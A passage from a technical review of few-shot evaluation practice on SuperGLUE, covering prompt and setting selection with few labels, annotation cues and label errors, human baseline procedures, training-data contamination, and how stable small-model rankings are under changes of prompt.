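| RTE | 70.8 | 68.7 | 76.7 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| WiC | 51.5 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| WSC | 82.5 | 83.1 | 86.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

Luck could explain the whole gap on CB, COPA, WiC and WSC, but the gap on BoolQ and RTE is larger than luck would produce, so the settings probably mattered there. The estimates in the last column are rough because stopping points from the same training run share more errors than two separate models do, which makes the estimates too high, while random variation in training makes them too low. Either way, 77.2 overstates what ADAPET would score on new items, even with the same settings.

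In a preliminary test, cross-validation needed 2,000 to 3,000 labeled examples to pick better-than-average settings on WiC and MultiRC, and on BoolQ it did no better than average even with 9,000. Perez and colleagues suspect that retraining with the chosen settings adds so much random variation that it hides the benefit of choosing them.

They recommend that researchers list every prompt they considered, count development items as training examples, and submit to the test server before looking at development scores. Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues (2021) followed this advice in *CLUES*, a few-shot benchmark with no development set and five training sets per task. But its test sets for text classification have only 210 items each, so scores on them are about as noisy as scores on RTE.

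### Combining templates instead of choosing one

Schick and Schütze, who developed PET, replied in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2022) that an experimenter may not need to choose a single template. They accept that nobody can reliably identify the best template from a few examples, but argue that PET avoids the problem by combining several.

They tested this on three datasets of news articles, reviews and questions, with 10 or 100 labelled examples and 23 templates per task. The combined classifier beat the best single template on every task. Four templates were almost as good as all 23, and adding meaningless templates until they outnumbered the sensible ones hardly changed the score. Text generated by a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model worked about as well as real text for PET's unlabelled examples.

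Then they entered PET in RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks. Each task has 50 labelled examples and hidden test labels, which rules out tuning on a development set. With four question-and-answer templates per task, PET averaged 69.6 macro-F1, while GPT-3 scored 62.7 and non-expert humans 73.5. PET came close to the human score on seven tasks, although on one of those the humans did worse than the majority baseline.

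RAFT is good evidence that few-shot fine-tuning can work without a development set. It doesn't show whether PET's SuperGLUE scores were inflated, because Schick and Schütze deliberately excluded SuperGLUE as too unlike practical work. They also applied what they had learned from earlier benchmarks to RAFT, including the choice of ALBERT. This is legitimate on new tasks, but on SuperGLUE it would mean reusing decisions that were based on SuperGLUE labels.

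On two SuperGLUE tasks, combining templates did worse than using only the best one. In *FewNLU*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ran the iterated version of PET with all its templates and with only the best. After three rounds, accuracy on RTE was 71.5 with all templates and 83.1 with the best, and accuracy on WiC was 59.7 with all templates and 63.4 with the best. In their RTE tests, one template scored about 80 and the other four scored between 61 and 69. Combining templates probably works well when most are reasonably good, and less well when one is much better than the rest.

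### Repeated random splits

Zheng and colleagues looked for a better way to choose settings from few labels. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Split the labelled examples at random into equal training and development halves, and do this four times.
2. Train a model with each combination of template, learning rate and other settings on each training half, and score it on the matching development half.
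3. Choose the combination with the highest average development score.
4. Report the average test score of the four models trained with that combination.

The test scores fit the item counts of SuperGLUE's public development sets, which evidently served as the test sets.

To check the procedure, they ranked all the combinations by small-development-set score and by test score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The table gives the results for PET with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa.

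| Task | Repeated splits, 64 labels | Cross-validation, 64 labels | Repeated splits, 32 labels | Cross-validation, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.71 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| CB | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| COPA | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| MultiRC | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| RTE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| WiC | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| WSC | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.09 | −0.17 |
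| Average | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

On average, repeated splits ranked the settings much better than cross-validation did. The correlation can only be high if the settings really differ, which may be why it is high on RTE, where one template did much better than the others. On WSC with 32 labels, the small development sets were almost no help in choosing between settings.

Ranking settings more accurately did not always produce a better model. With 64 labels, repeated splits gave a test average of 79.0 and cross-validation 78.7. With 32 labels, cross-validation scored higher, at 74.6 against 73.6, although Zheng and colleagues write that the number of labels did not affect their conclusion. With 32 examples, repeated splits leave only 16 for training, while four-part cross-validation leaves 24, so the better choice of settings may not have made up for the lost training data.

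They also varied how often training paused to check the development score. The standard deviation across these settings was 2.4 points on BoolQ and 3.0 on RTE for the development score, but only 0.8 and 0.5 for the test score. More frequent checks give more chances to stop when the development score happens to be high, so a high score can partly reflect luck.

### The revised scores

Zheng and colleagues then used repeated splits to retest several published methods on ALBERT. The table shows the published scores, then the new ones. FlipDA creates extra training examples by altering the labelled ones.

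| Method | RTE | WiC | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET | 69.8 → 72.8 | 52.4 → 53.9 | 95.0 → 81.75 |
| iPET | 74.0 → 72.4 | 52.2 → 54.8 | 95.0 → 84.0 |
| ADAPET | 76.5 → 74.3 | 54.4 → 58.1 | 89.0 → 81.75 |
| P-tuning | 76.5 → 63.3 | 56.3 → 55.5 | 87.0 → 85.25 |
| FlipDA | 70.7 → 70.9 | 54.1 → 57.2 | 89.2 → 87.5 |

These new scores are based on 64 labels per task, 32 for training and 32 for choosing settings. The description of the retest mentions only the 32 training examples, but its PET scores for DeBERTa are identical to those from the 64-label experiment, and Mukherjee and colleagues also list FewNLU as a 64-example benchmark. The new scores can't be compared directly with 32-label results, because PET with DeBERTa averaged 5.4 points lower with only 32 labels in total.

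Zheng and colleagues conclude that earlier papers generally overestimated scores on RTE and COPA. All five COPA scores in the table fell despite the extra labels, but two of the RTE scores and most of the WiC scores rose.

Differences other than tuning may also have contributed to the two largest drops. PET's published COPA score of 95.0 came from its final combined classifier, while the new score of 81.75 is an average over single models. P-tuning's RTE score fell by 13 points, but its developers had trained it for 3,500 steps and the retest allowed at most 500.

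The retest also changed the comparison between PET and ADAPET. With ALBERT, ADAPET averaged 74.4 and PET 70.7, but both averaged 79.0 with DeBERTa. About 70% of ADAPET's lead with ALBERT came from CB, where its macro-F1 was 90.0 and PET's was 62.6. That gap depends heavily on the five neutral items. With DeBERTa, PET's macro-F1 on CB rose to 88.6. A fine-tuning method that improves one small model may therefore not improve another.

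FewNLU's headline result depends on choosing settings by their test scores, which its own procedure was meant to prevent. Zheng and colleagues tried every combination of five methods, five ways of training and an optional extra training objective, 50 in all, and reported the best combination for each task. These averaged 85.4 over seven tasks, compared with 84.0 for the best single method on the same metrics. Picking the highest of 50 test scores for each task could easily produce that 1.4-point lead.

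### Choosing a template without labels

If labels are scarce, an experimenter can look at the model's predictions alone. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, chose the template with the highest mutual information between the items and the model's answers:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

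H is entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the labels and zero when one label gets all of it. Suppose that with one template the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on half the items and 0.1 on the other half. The average prediction is 0.5, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on every item with another template, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. The method therefore avoids templates with strong label bias. It can't detect swapped labels, because a model that is confidently wrong on every item gets the same value as one that is confidently right.

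Sorensen and colleagues tested 20 templates on each of eight datasets, including BoolQ, COPA and WiC, with models of 124 million to 175 billion parameters. For the largest model, the template chosen without labels closed 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's. When only a few examples were available, this method also worked better than labelling those examples and choosing the template with the highest accuracy on them. The method was unreliable on COPA and WiC for smaller models, where no template did significantly better than chance.

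In *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared several methods for choosing prompts without extra labels. They used 13 datasets, including RTE, CB and COPA, with 100 templates for each, and report detailed results for OPT-2.7B. No existing method was best in every case. The one with the highest average chose templates that reached 87.8% of the best template's macro-F1. New variants of the mutual information method raised this to 95.0%, and adding a correction for label bias raised it to 96.9%.

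These percentages are encouraging for small models, but Yang and colleagues left out datasets on which every template did worse than guessing, and those are the hard cases for small models on SuperGLUE. They also used the labels of the 13 datasets to choose the best variant, so it still needs to be tested on new tasks.

### Prompt selection in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, a language model often also writes the candidate prompts and revises them based on its mistakes. This produces many more candidates than a person would write, so it is more likely that one will score well by chance. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still describes scores on small labelled sets as unreliable and overfitting as common.

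Some of the failures are large. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the starting prompt scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but a 28-point gap is too wide to be chance. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right and then differed by 8.3 points on 120 new items. In *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026), nine versions of a prompt scored on average 9.4 points lower on new data than on the data used for choosing. The version that scored best on the data used for choosing was below the median on the new data.

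Other results show that part of the gain can carry over to new items. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on the items used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tests choices made with 8 to 256 labelled items on 600 others. The measured gains shrank by about as much as a simple model of random noise predicts. An experimenter could therefore use the number of items and candidates to estimate the inflation in advance.

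*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) presents a method for choosing prompts without any labels. A language model acts as judge and picks the better of the outputs that two prompts produce for the same item. On a task like BoolQ, the judge would have to answer the question itself to choose between "yes" and "no". If the judge is a much larger model, the small model's prompt has in effect been tuned on the larger model's labels.

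Choosing prompts and settings well with about 32 labels therefore remains difficult, and current practice mostly relies on having more labels. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) presents a setup with up to 200 training and 300 validation items as economical. COPA has 500 public labelled items and CB has 306, so this setup could use all of them on either task and leave none for measuring the result.

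## Checks of the task data: cues, label errors, human scores and leaked text

The experiments so far vary the prompt, the scoring or the examples, but they don't check the task items themselves. A model can get an item right because one word gives the answer away, or because the answer was in its training text. It can also lose a point for a correct answer if the official label is wrong.

### Cue words in COPA

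A COPA item offers two alternatives, and neither should look right without the premise. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, tested this by counting words in 500 items. For each word, they took the items where it appears in only one alternative and calculated how often that alternative was correct. The alternative containing "a" was correct in 57.5% of 106 items, the one containing "was" in 61.8% of 55, and the one containing "the" in 38.8% of 85. RoBERTa, trained on the alternatives without the premise, reached 59.6% accuracy, above the expected 50%.

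Kavumba and colleagues then wrote a second premise for each of the 500 items, so that the other alternative became correct. One original item has the premise "The stain came out of the shirt" and the answer "I bleached the shirt." With the new premise, "The shirt did not have a hole anymore," the answer is "I patched the shirt." In the combined set, called Balanced COPA, every word appears equally often in right and wrong alternatives. Crowdworkers correctly answered 100 of 100 original items and 97 of 100 new ones.

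To see whether models used the cues, they split COPA's 500 test items into 190 "easy" ones, which the model that wasn't shown the premises got right in all three training runs, and 310 "hard" ones.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | original | 83.9 | 71.9 | 76.5 |
| BERT-large | balanced | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | original | 91.6 | 85.3 | 87.7 |
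| RoBERTa-large | balanced | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

Training on the balanced set removed BERT's 12-point gap and lowered its overall score by only two points, which is within the variation between runs. BERT evidently used the cues when they predicted the answer, but it scored almost as well without them.

These cues should matter much less in a few-shot test. Among 32 examples, about seven would have "a" in only one alternative, and that alternative would be correct in roughly four of them, which is too weak a pattern to learn. Pretraining can still lead a model to favor the alternative that is more likely in general. When Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-3 without the premise, it scored 55% to 57%, so the guessing level on COPA is slightly above 50%.

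*Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) reports that RoBERTa averaged 78% on COPA when the words of each alternative were in random order, and treats this as evidence of superficial cues. The result shows only that most items don't require word order. If the premise is that a man broke his toe, a person could also pick out the jumbled alternative containing "hammer", "dropped" and "foot". A model may still need to know that a dropped hammer can break a toe.

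### Fragments and twin sentences in WSC

Most WSC puzzles come in pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", the pronoun refers to the trophy, and changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model could solve such puzzles from fragments. They used the original collection of 273 puzzles, from which SuperGLUE takes many of its WSC training and development items. Their model was RoBERTa-large, trained on WinoGrande, a much larger set of similar puzzles.

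RoBERTa got 89.7% of the full sentences right. When it saw only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", and had to choose between the two nouns, it still got 64.9%. When only the nouns were cut from the sentence, it got 60.7%. A person could only guess the answer for most of these fragments. Some of the sentences can be solved by word association. For example, "unnecessary" goes better with crutches than with ankles. Without the 37 sentences that earlier researchers had marked as associative, the two fragment scores fell to 59.9% and 58.1%.

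Elazar and colleagues propose giving a point only when a model solves both sentences of a pair, which lowers the chance score from 50% to 25%. Under this rule, RoBERTa's score on full sentences drops from 89.7 to 79.4. They also tested models that had not been trained on the puzzles, by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun and having the model choose between words such as "large" and "small".

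| Model, no puzzle training | Single sentences | Both of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.5 | 15.2 |
| BERT-large | 61.4 | 23.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9 | 47.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8 | 57.6 |

BERT-base's scores are consistent with it solving both sentences in 14 of 92 pairs, one sentence in 76 and neither in two. It therefore chose the same word for both sentences in most pairs, which is label bias again. Ordinary accuracy gives a model half marks for such a pair, as does SuperGLUE, which scores each WSC item separately.

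Random guessing would get about 25% of pairs right. RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge scored far above that on WSC, so the conclusion by Elazar and colleagues that all the models performed at random is too strong for that dataset. Elazar and colleagues discount the WSC results because of the cues and rely on WinoGrande, where no model without training got more than 20.8% of pairs right. Those scores are below chance, which also suggests a fixed preference for one word.

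### Wrong and disputed labels

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, checked five SuperGLUE tasks for items with doubtful labels. The table gives some of their examples.

| Task | Item | Official label | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel? | yes | The passage calls shower gel an acceptable substitute for shampoo |
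| BoolQ | Can a player be substituted twice in football? | yes | The passage is about how many substitutions a team may make |
| MultiRC | What changes the motion of a moving object? | "Mass of the object" true, "The object's mass" false | The two answers mean the same |
| RTE | Few women sit in parliament in most Pacific countries, so women are poorly represented in parliament | entailment | The premise covers only one region |
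| WiC | "Criticism" of a senator by his opponent, and public "criticism" of a politician | different senses | Both uses have the same meaning in WordNet, a lexical database |

Declerck and colleagues picked these items by hand and give no error rates, so the list shows that flaws exist but not how common they are. Some of their objections are debatable. In one RTE item, a company claims that former employees revealed trade secrets, and the hypothesis is that trade secrets were stolen. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the label "not entailment" is wrong, but the company's claim doesn't establish that a theft happened.

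A simple calculation shows how much wrong labels could matter. If a share e of the labels on a two-label task are wrong, and a model's true accuracy is a, its expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a + e − 2ae

This assumes that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the items the model gets right and wrong. With 5% wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86.0%, and one with a true accuracy of 55% scores 54.5%. The gap between any two models shrinks by a tenth. Label errors therefore barely change the scores of small models near chance, but they limit how high a strong model can score.

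Label errors lower MultiRC's exact-match score more, because one wrong label makes a correct system fail the whole question. With five candidate answers per question and 5% wrong labels, a perfect system would get an exact match on 0.95⁵, or 77%, of questions. In one item about an art collector's age at death, the labels mark "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" and "80" as wrong, so no consistent reader could match all four.

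### A shortcut in CB

CB takes its hypothesis from a clause inside the text. For example, the hypothesis from "I don't think they should abolish it" is "they should abolish it", and the label is contradiction. CB's annotators judged whether the speaker seems committed to the truth of the clause. By that standard the label is right, because somebody who says this normally means that they should not abolish it. Declerck and colleagues object to the label because not believing something doesn't make it false. If a template is about what strictly follows from the text, the model answers a different question from the annotators, so some errors on CB may come from the template.

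Their more serious criticism is that a CB item's label is usually contradiction if the text negates the clause with a phrase like "don't think", and entailment if the clause appears without a negation. Results from Wang and colleagues' word-vector system, which ignores word order, support this. The system scored 71.2% on CB, 23 points above the majority baseline, but only 49.7% on RTE and 51.6% on COPA.

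This cue is strong enough for a model to learn from 32 examples, and an instruction-trained model may apply it without any. It doesn't help with the neutral label. GPT-3 got 46 of the 56 CB items right but none of the neutral ones, which is about what a model using this cue would get. A high CB accuracy with a low macro-F1 is therefore weak evidence that a model understands entailment.

### What 80% on WiC means

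Four people each labelled 100 WiC test items without a dictionary and scored between 79% and 82%. Guesses are right half the time, so people who guessed on about 40% of the items and were certain of the rest would get similar scores.

Declerck and colleagues also had 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen label six WiC items. The majority agreed with the official label on only three. For "picture" in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", 18 people saw the same sense, but the official label is "different". For "fall asleep" and "fell to pieces", 17 of 24 saw different senses, but the official label is "same". Six items are too few to estimate how common such disputes are, especially if the organisers chose contested ones. More votes wouldn't fix these items, because the majority disagrees with the dictionary.

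WiC's labels follow the sense divisions of WordNet, VerbNet and Wiktionary, and a model can hardly learn those divisions from 32 examples. But disputed senses do not explain few-shot scores near 50, because a model that judged word senses as well as these four people would score about 80 without any training on WiC.

### How the human scores were obtained

Declerck and colleagues compared the procedures behind the human estimates and found large differences.

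| Task | Test items people answered | How their answers became a score | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, CB, COPA, WSC | 100 per task | majority vote of five | $23.75 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | majority vote of five | $17 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | average of four people's scores | not given |
| MultiRC | 166 passages | majority vote of four | not given |
| ReCoRD | 10,000 | not given | $3.60 |

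Two entries are uncertain. For WSC, an appendix to the same paper gives 146 items, which is the whole test set. For MultiRC, the paper counts the human test as covering the full test set, but Wang and colleagues note that the human score comes from an earlier, smaller version of that set.

A majority vote is usually more accurate than the individual voters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. The human scores of 93.6 on RTE and 80.0 on WiC therefore don't show that people find WiC much harder, although the Copenhagen votes suggest that voting would help less on WiC.

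Other choices also raised or lowered the estimated human scores. For the four tasks in the first row, only workers who scored at or above the median in a training phase could take part, which raises the score. Wang and colleagues also kept only CB items with more than 80% agreement among the original annotators, so the human accuracy of 98.9 partly reflects this selection. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay reduced the ReCoRD score, and that flawed labels and unclear guidelines reduced others. As evidence, they cite Nangia and Bowman's GLUE study, where people's lead over systems grew by more than three points on items where all five annotators agreed.

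The samples were also small. BoolQ's human score of 89.0 has a standard error of 3.1 points, and a perfect score on 100 COPA items is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 96.3%. These errors alone give the human average of 89.8 a standard error of at least half a point, so the DeBERTa ensemble's score of 90.3 was not clearly better. Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, but that nobody could claim the opposite either.

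### GPT-3's training text

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark items from GPT-3's training text. They searched for runs of 13 words shared with a development or test item and cut them out along with the surrounding text. A bug caused some matches to be missed, mainly in long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they measured the effect of the remaining overlap instead. They flagged every item that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with the training text, depending on the task, and compared GPT-3's accuracy on flagged and unflagged items.

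| Task | Share of items flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 61% | 90.3 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | 60% | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| MultiRC | 59% | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| WSC | 40% | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| WiC | 8% | 53.1 | 51.3 |
| RTE | 8% | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| CB | 7% | 100.0 | 78.8 |
| COPA | 3% | 100.0 | 92.8 |

The large gaps on CB and COPA rest on four and three flagged items, respectively, which are too few to support a conclusion. On BoolQ, MultiRC and WSC, GPT-3 did slightly worse on the flagged items. A match often means only that the passage was in the training data. On three similar reading tasks outside SuperGLUE, Brown and colleagues found the source text in every match they inspected, but never the questions with their answers.

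ReCoRD is the exception. Its 2.1-point gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the flagged articles may be easier. Even if leaked text caused the whole gap, it would add only 1.3 points to the ReCoRD score and less than 0.2 to the SuperGLUE average. Brown and colleagues also found 132 of the 273 original Winograd puzzles in the training text, in a different format from their test. On this evidence, leaked text did little to raise GPT-3's SuperGLUE score. However, the method can't detect paraphrases, and flagged and unflagged items may differ in difficulty.

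### Leaks in open training data

Researchers can search the training text of open models directly. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) distinguishes items that leak with their labels, which makes a test set unusable, from items that leak without them. The share of GLUE test inputs found in C4, a widely used web corpus, ranged from under 2% to over 50%, depending on the task.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four corpora for test items whose parts all appear in the same document. RedPajama, an open corpus, contained every COPA test item, and the search also found WSC, WiC and RTE items in the corpora. The paper concludes that such benchmarks are unusable for fair evaluation of models trained on this text. That is a sensible precaution, but the search did not check whether the labels also appeared or measure any effect on scores. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024)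 estimated that effect and found no significant gain on COPA, but gains on many other benchmarks.

Evidence of leaks from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns benchmarks other than SuperGLUE. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched for 24 benchmarks, none from SuperGLUE, and reports more than trivial leaks for 12. In DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus, it found leaks of 40.1% of sampled items from the reading test SQuAD and 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6% of the leaked items in that corpus appeared with their answers.

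*Gaperon* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-1B, a small model whose training text included DCLM data, scored 4.3 points higher on items of the sentence-completion test HellaSwag that had exact matches in the model's training data. *Infini-gram mini* found no leaked HellaSwag items in DCLM-baseline. The two papers used different search methods and did not search exactly the same text, so a benchmark that looks clean in one search may not be clean in another. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) goes beyond word matching by turning texts into vectors, but covers only 1% of the pretraining text of the open model Olmo 3.

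A developer's statement that a model is "decontaminated" may also not cover SuperGLUE. *FLUX* (2026), which describes models of 530 million to 3 billion parameters, reports removing matches with a list of benchmarks that includes MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande but no SuperGLUE tasks.

### Instruction training on SuperGLUE

A model can also learn SuperGLUE's tasks without seeing any test items. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) lists 309 tasks available for instruction training, and its Flan 2021 part includes all eight SuperGLUE tasks. A model trained on that collection may have seen thousands of labelled WiC items in several templates before it receives a few-shot prompt with 32 examples.

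Even a model without a separate instruction-training stage may have been trained on such tasks during pretraining. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an open pretraining corpus, contains tasks from the later Flan Collection, including a Croatian version of COPA.

SuperGLUE's original rules allow this. Wang and colleagues let systems use almost any public or private data, including the official training sets, because they were testing systems with plenty of labels. But "few-shot" suggests that the model learned the task from about 32 labels. If its training included the task, the examples in the prompt may only help it identify the task. Sanh and colleagues avoided this problem by testing T0 on tasks left out of its training.

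Published scores rarely show whether a model's instruction data included a task's training set. Without examples, Qwen3-8B scored 65.7 on WiC, only 2.5 points below its score after fine-tuning. A gap this small would be expected if its instruction data had included WiC's training set, but a generally more capable model could produce the same result. When comparing two small models, this uncertainty can matter more than a leaked test item, since training on the full training set raises scores on some tasks by ten points or more.

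Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, tested for contamination by comparing datasets released before and after a model's training data was collected. After controlling for difficulty, they found that GPT-3-series models and several open models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. On classification tasks that could not have leaked, the models rarely beat the majority baseline by a significant margin, with or without examples in the prompt. These results cover models from 2023 or earlier and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones. But SuperGLUE came out in 2019, before the training data for any small model in use today was collected, and it has no newer items for comparison.

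### Does the average measure general understanding?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. They are concerned about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures.

This objection is hard to dismiss because of how Wang and colleagues chose SuperGLUE's tasks. They looked for tasks that were hard for BERT, had public training data and could be scored automatically. They ruled out tasks that needed specialist knowledge, and they rejected some text-generation tasks because automatic scores for them match human judgement poorly. Tasks can meet these practical requirements without representing what understanding English involves. No SuperGLUE task requires a model to hold a conversation, write a summary or explain an answer.

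Wang and colleagues describe SuperGLUE as a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language understanding. In its defence, its eight tasks vary in format, source and amount of training data, and most college-educated English speakers can do them. A training method that improves results on all eight is probably more general than one that improves a single task. This is a better reason to use SuperGLUE to compare methods, as its designers intended, than to treat one model's average score as its level of understanding.

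If the eight tasks measured a single ability, scores on them should rise together as models grow. The GPT-3 results also count against this reading. Between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters, GPT-3's ReCoRD score rose by 18 points, while its RTE and WiC scores stayed near chance. Prompts that failed to draw out an ability could explain part of this difference, but then the average would also measure the prompts.

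## Whether the ranking of small models survives a change of prompt or software

A change of prompt can alter the ranking only if it changes some models' accuracy more than others'. Testing this requires running several models on the same prompts. Most experiments that do so use tasks outside SuperGLUE, but one includes BoolQ.

### Whether a good template transfers

In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 19 pretrained models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four classification tasks. The models had to label film reviews as positive or negative and sort news items, encyclopedia entries and questions by type. They built the templates by combining different options for the word before the text (such as "input:"), the phrase containing the label word (such as "It was positive."), and the spaces or line breaks between them. This gave 216 templates for film reviews and 168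 for each of the other tasks.

They drew 30 templates at random, ranked them separately for each model, and compared the ten best templates for every pair of models. They measured overlap as the number of templates on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two models that share k templates have an overlap of k / (20 − k). Only a few pairs had an overlap above 0.5, which takes at least seven shared templates. Two lists of ten drawn at random from the 30 would share 3.3 on average. How well a template works for one model is therefore a poor predictor of how well it works for another, even within a family such as Falcon or Llama.

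Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since templates with nearly equal scores can swap places by chance. But overlap is also low for a single model when only the scoring rule changes. When calibration replaced the plain rule, about five to seven of a model's ten best templates stayed in its top ten, depending on the task.

Models can keep the same ranking even when overlap is low, but Voronov and colleagues give one example in which the ranking changes. With one film-review template, Llama-2-70B scored 76% and Falcon-40B scored 73%. With another, Llama-2-70B scored 72% and Falcon-40B scored 79%.

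Their averages allow a rough estimate of how often a smaller model would outscore a larger one. With two solved examples, Falcon-1B averaged 65% on film reviews and Falcon-7B averaged 77%, with standard deviations of 17 and 16 points across templates and example sets. If the scores are roughly normal and each model gets its own random template and examples, the smaller model scores higher about 30% of the time. With four examples, the gap is only six points and the figure rises to about 39%. Using the same template for both models would lower these figures somewhat, to the extent that the same templates work well for both.

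### Averaging predictions over templates

Voronov and colleagues' remedy is to run each item through several templates, average the probabilities for each label, and choose the label with the highest average. Suppose three templates give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.20. Two of the three are above 0.5, but the average is 0.45, so the answer is "no". They also tried choosing the label that came first in the most templates, but this worked badly on tasks with many labels.

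Four or five templates gave most of the benefit. An ensemble of five raised Falcon-1B's accuracy on film reviews from 65% to 74% and cut its standard deviation from 17 points to 7. Falcon-7B's accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, and its standard deviation fell below one point. By the same rough calculation as before, the chance that the smaller model wins drops from 30% to 16%. With calibration added, it drops from about 36% to 4%. These standard deviations come from only five runs, but they suggest that an ensemble makes a ranking much more repeatable.

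The method multiplies the computation by the number of templates, and its score no longer describes a single prompt. Falcon-7B's accuracy is 81% with five prompts combined, but averages 77% when only one of them is used.

### How far models move in a ranking

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, measured changes in rank directly. Fifteen models of 1 to 70 billion parameters summarised 850 EU legal documents with three prompts: a generic one, one that described a role and a context, and one that requested four specific sections. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median model's score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models.

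Some models moved by up to seven places overall, and by up to ten on one of the three metrics behind the overall score, because many models in the middle of the ranking have nearly equal scores. If the 15 models were evenly spaced, 0.017 apart, a change of 0.034 would move a model only two places. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, averaged 0.683 between two prompts, which means about 17 of the 105 pairs changed order. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart with every prompt.

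The 14% figure doesn't carry over to SuperGLUE, because summaries have no label words and no guessing level, but the ranking still depends on how far apart the models score. Comparisons of small models usually cover a narrower range than 1 to 70 billion parameters, so the same prompt effect would be a larger share of the spread in scores. In the zero-shot table by Collado-Montañez and colleagues, the five smallest models are within four points of one another on BoolQ, and a modest prompt effect could put them in almost any order.

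Smaller changes to the prompt can leave the order nearly intact. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) proposed *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models, and tried three variants of its prompts on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One variant changed punctuation, spacing and the word "Answer", another replaced three of the five solved examples, and the last did both. Comparing each pair of models on three multiple-choice tasks gives 30 comparisons, and only one reversed under any variant. It was between Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B on easy science questions, where the models were 0.3 points apart with the original prompts.

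This looks more reassuring than the results from *Mind Your Format*, but the set-ups differ. Gu and colleagues gave each model five hand-picked examples with balanced labels and kept the wording natural, while Voronov and colleagues used two random examples and combined template parts freely. The five models were also mostly far apart in ability, so their stable order is only weak evidence that two models a point apart would keep theirs.

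### BoolQ in two formats

Gu and colleagues also tested 15 pretrained models on 1,000 BoolQ items in two formats. In the completion format, the experimenter compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after the question. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the two answers as options A and B, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the letters. The table gives the accuracy and rank in each format for the 13 models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

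| Model | Completion | Place | Lettered | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89.3 | 1 | 87.2 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 87.5 | 2 | 84.8 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.1 | 3 | 57.5 | 9 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 85.9 | 4 | 82.0 | 3 |
| MPT-7B | 82.4 | 5 | 44.6 | 12 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 82.3 | 6 | 60.1 | 8 |
| OLMo-7B | 78.7 | 7 | 67.5 | 4 |
| Falcon-7B | 78.2 | 8 | 48.1 | 11 |
| RPJ-INCITE-7B | 72.0 | 9 | 64.2 | 5 |
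| Pythia-6.7B | 68.7 | 10 | 64.0 | 6 |
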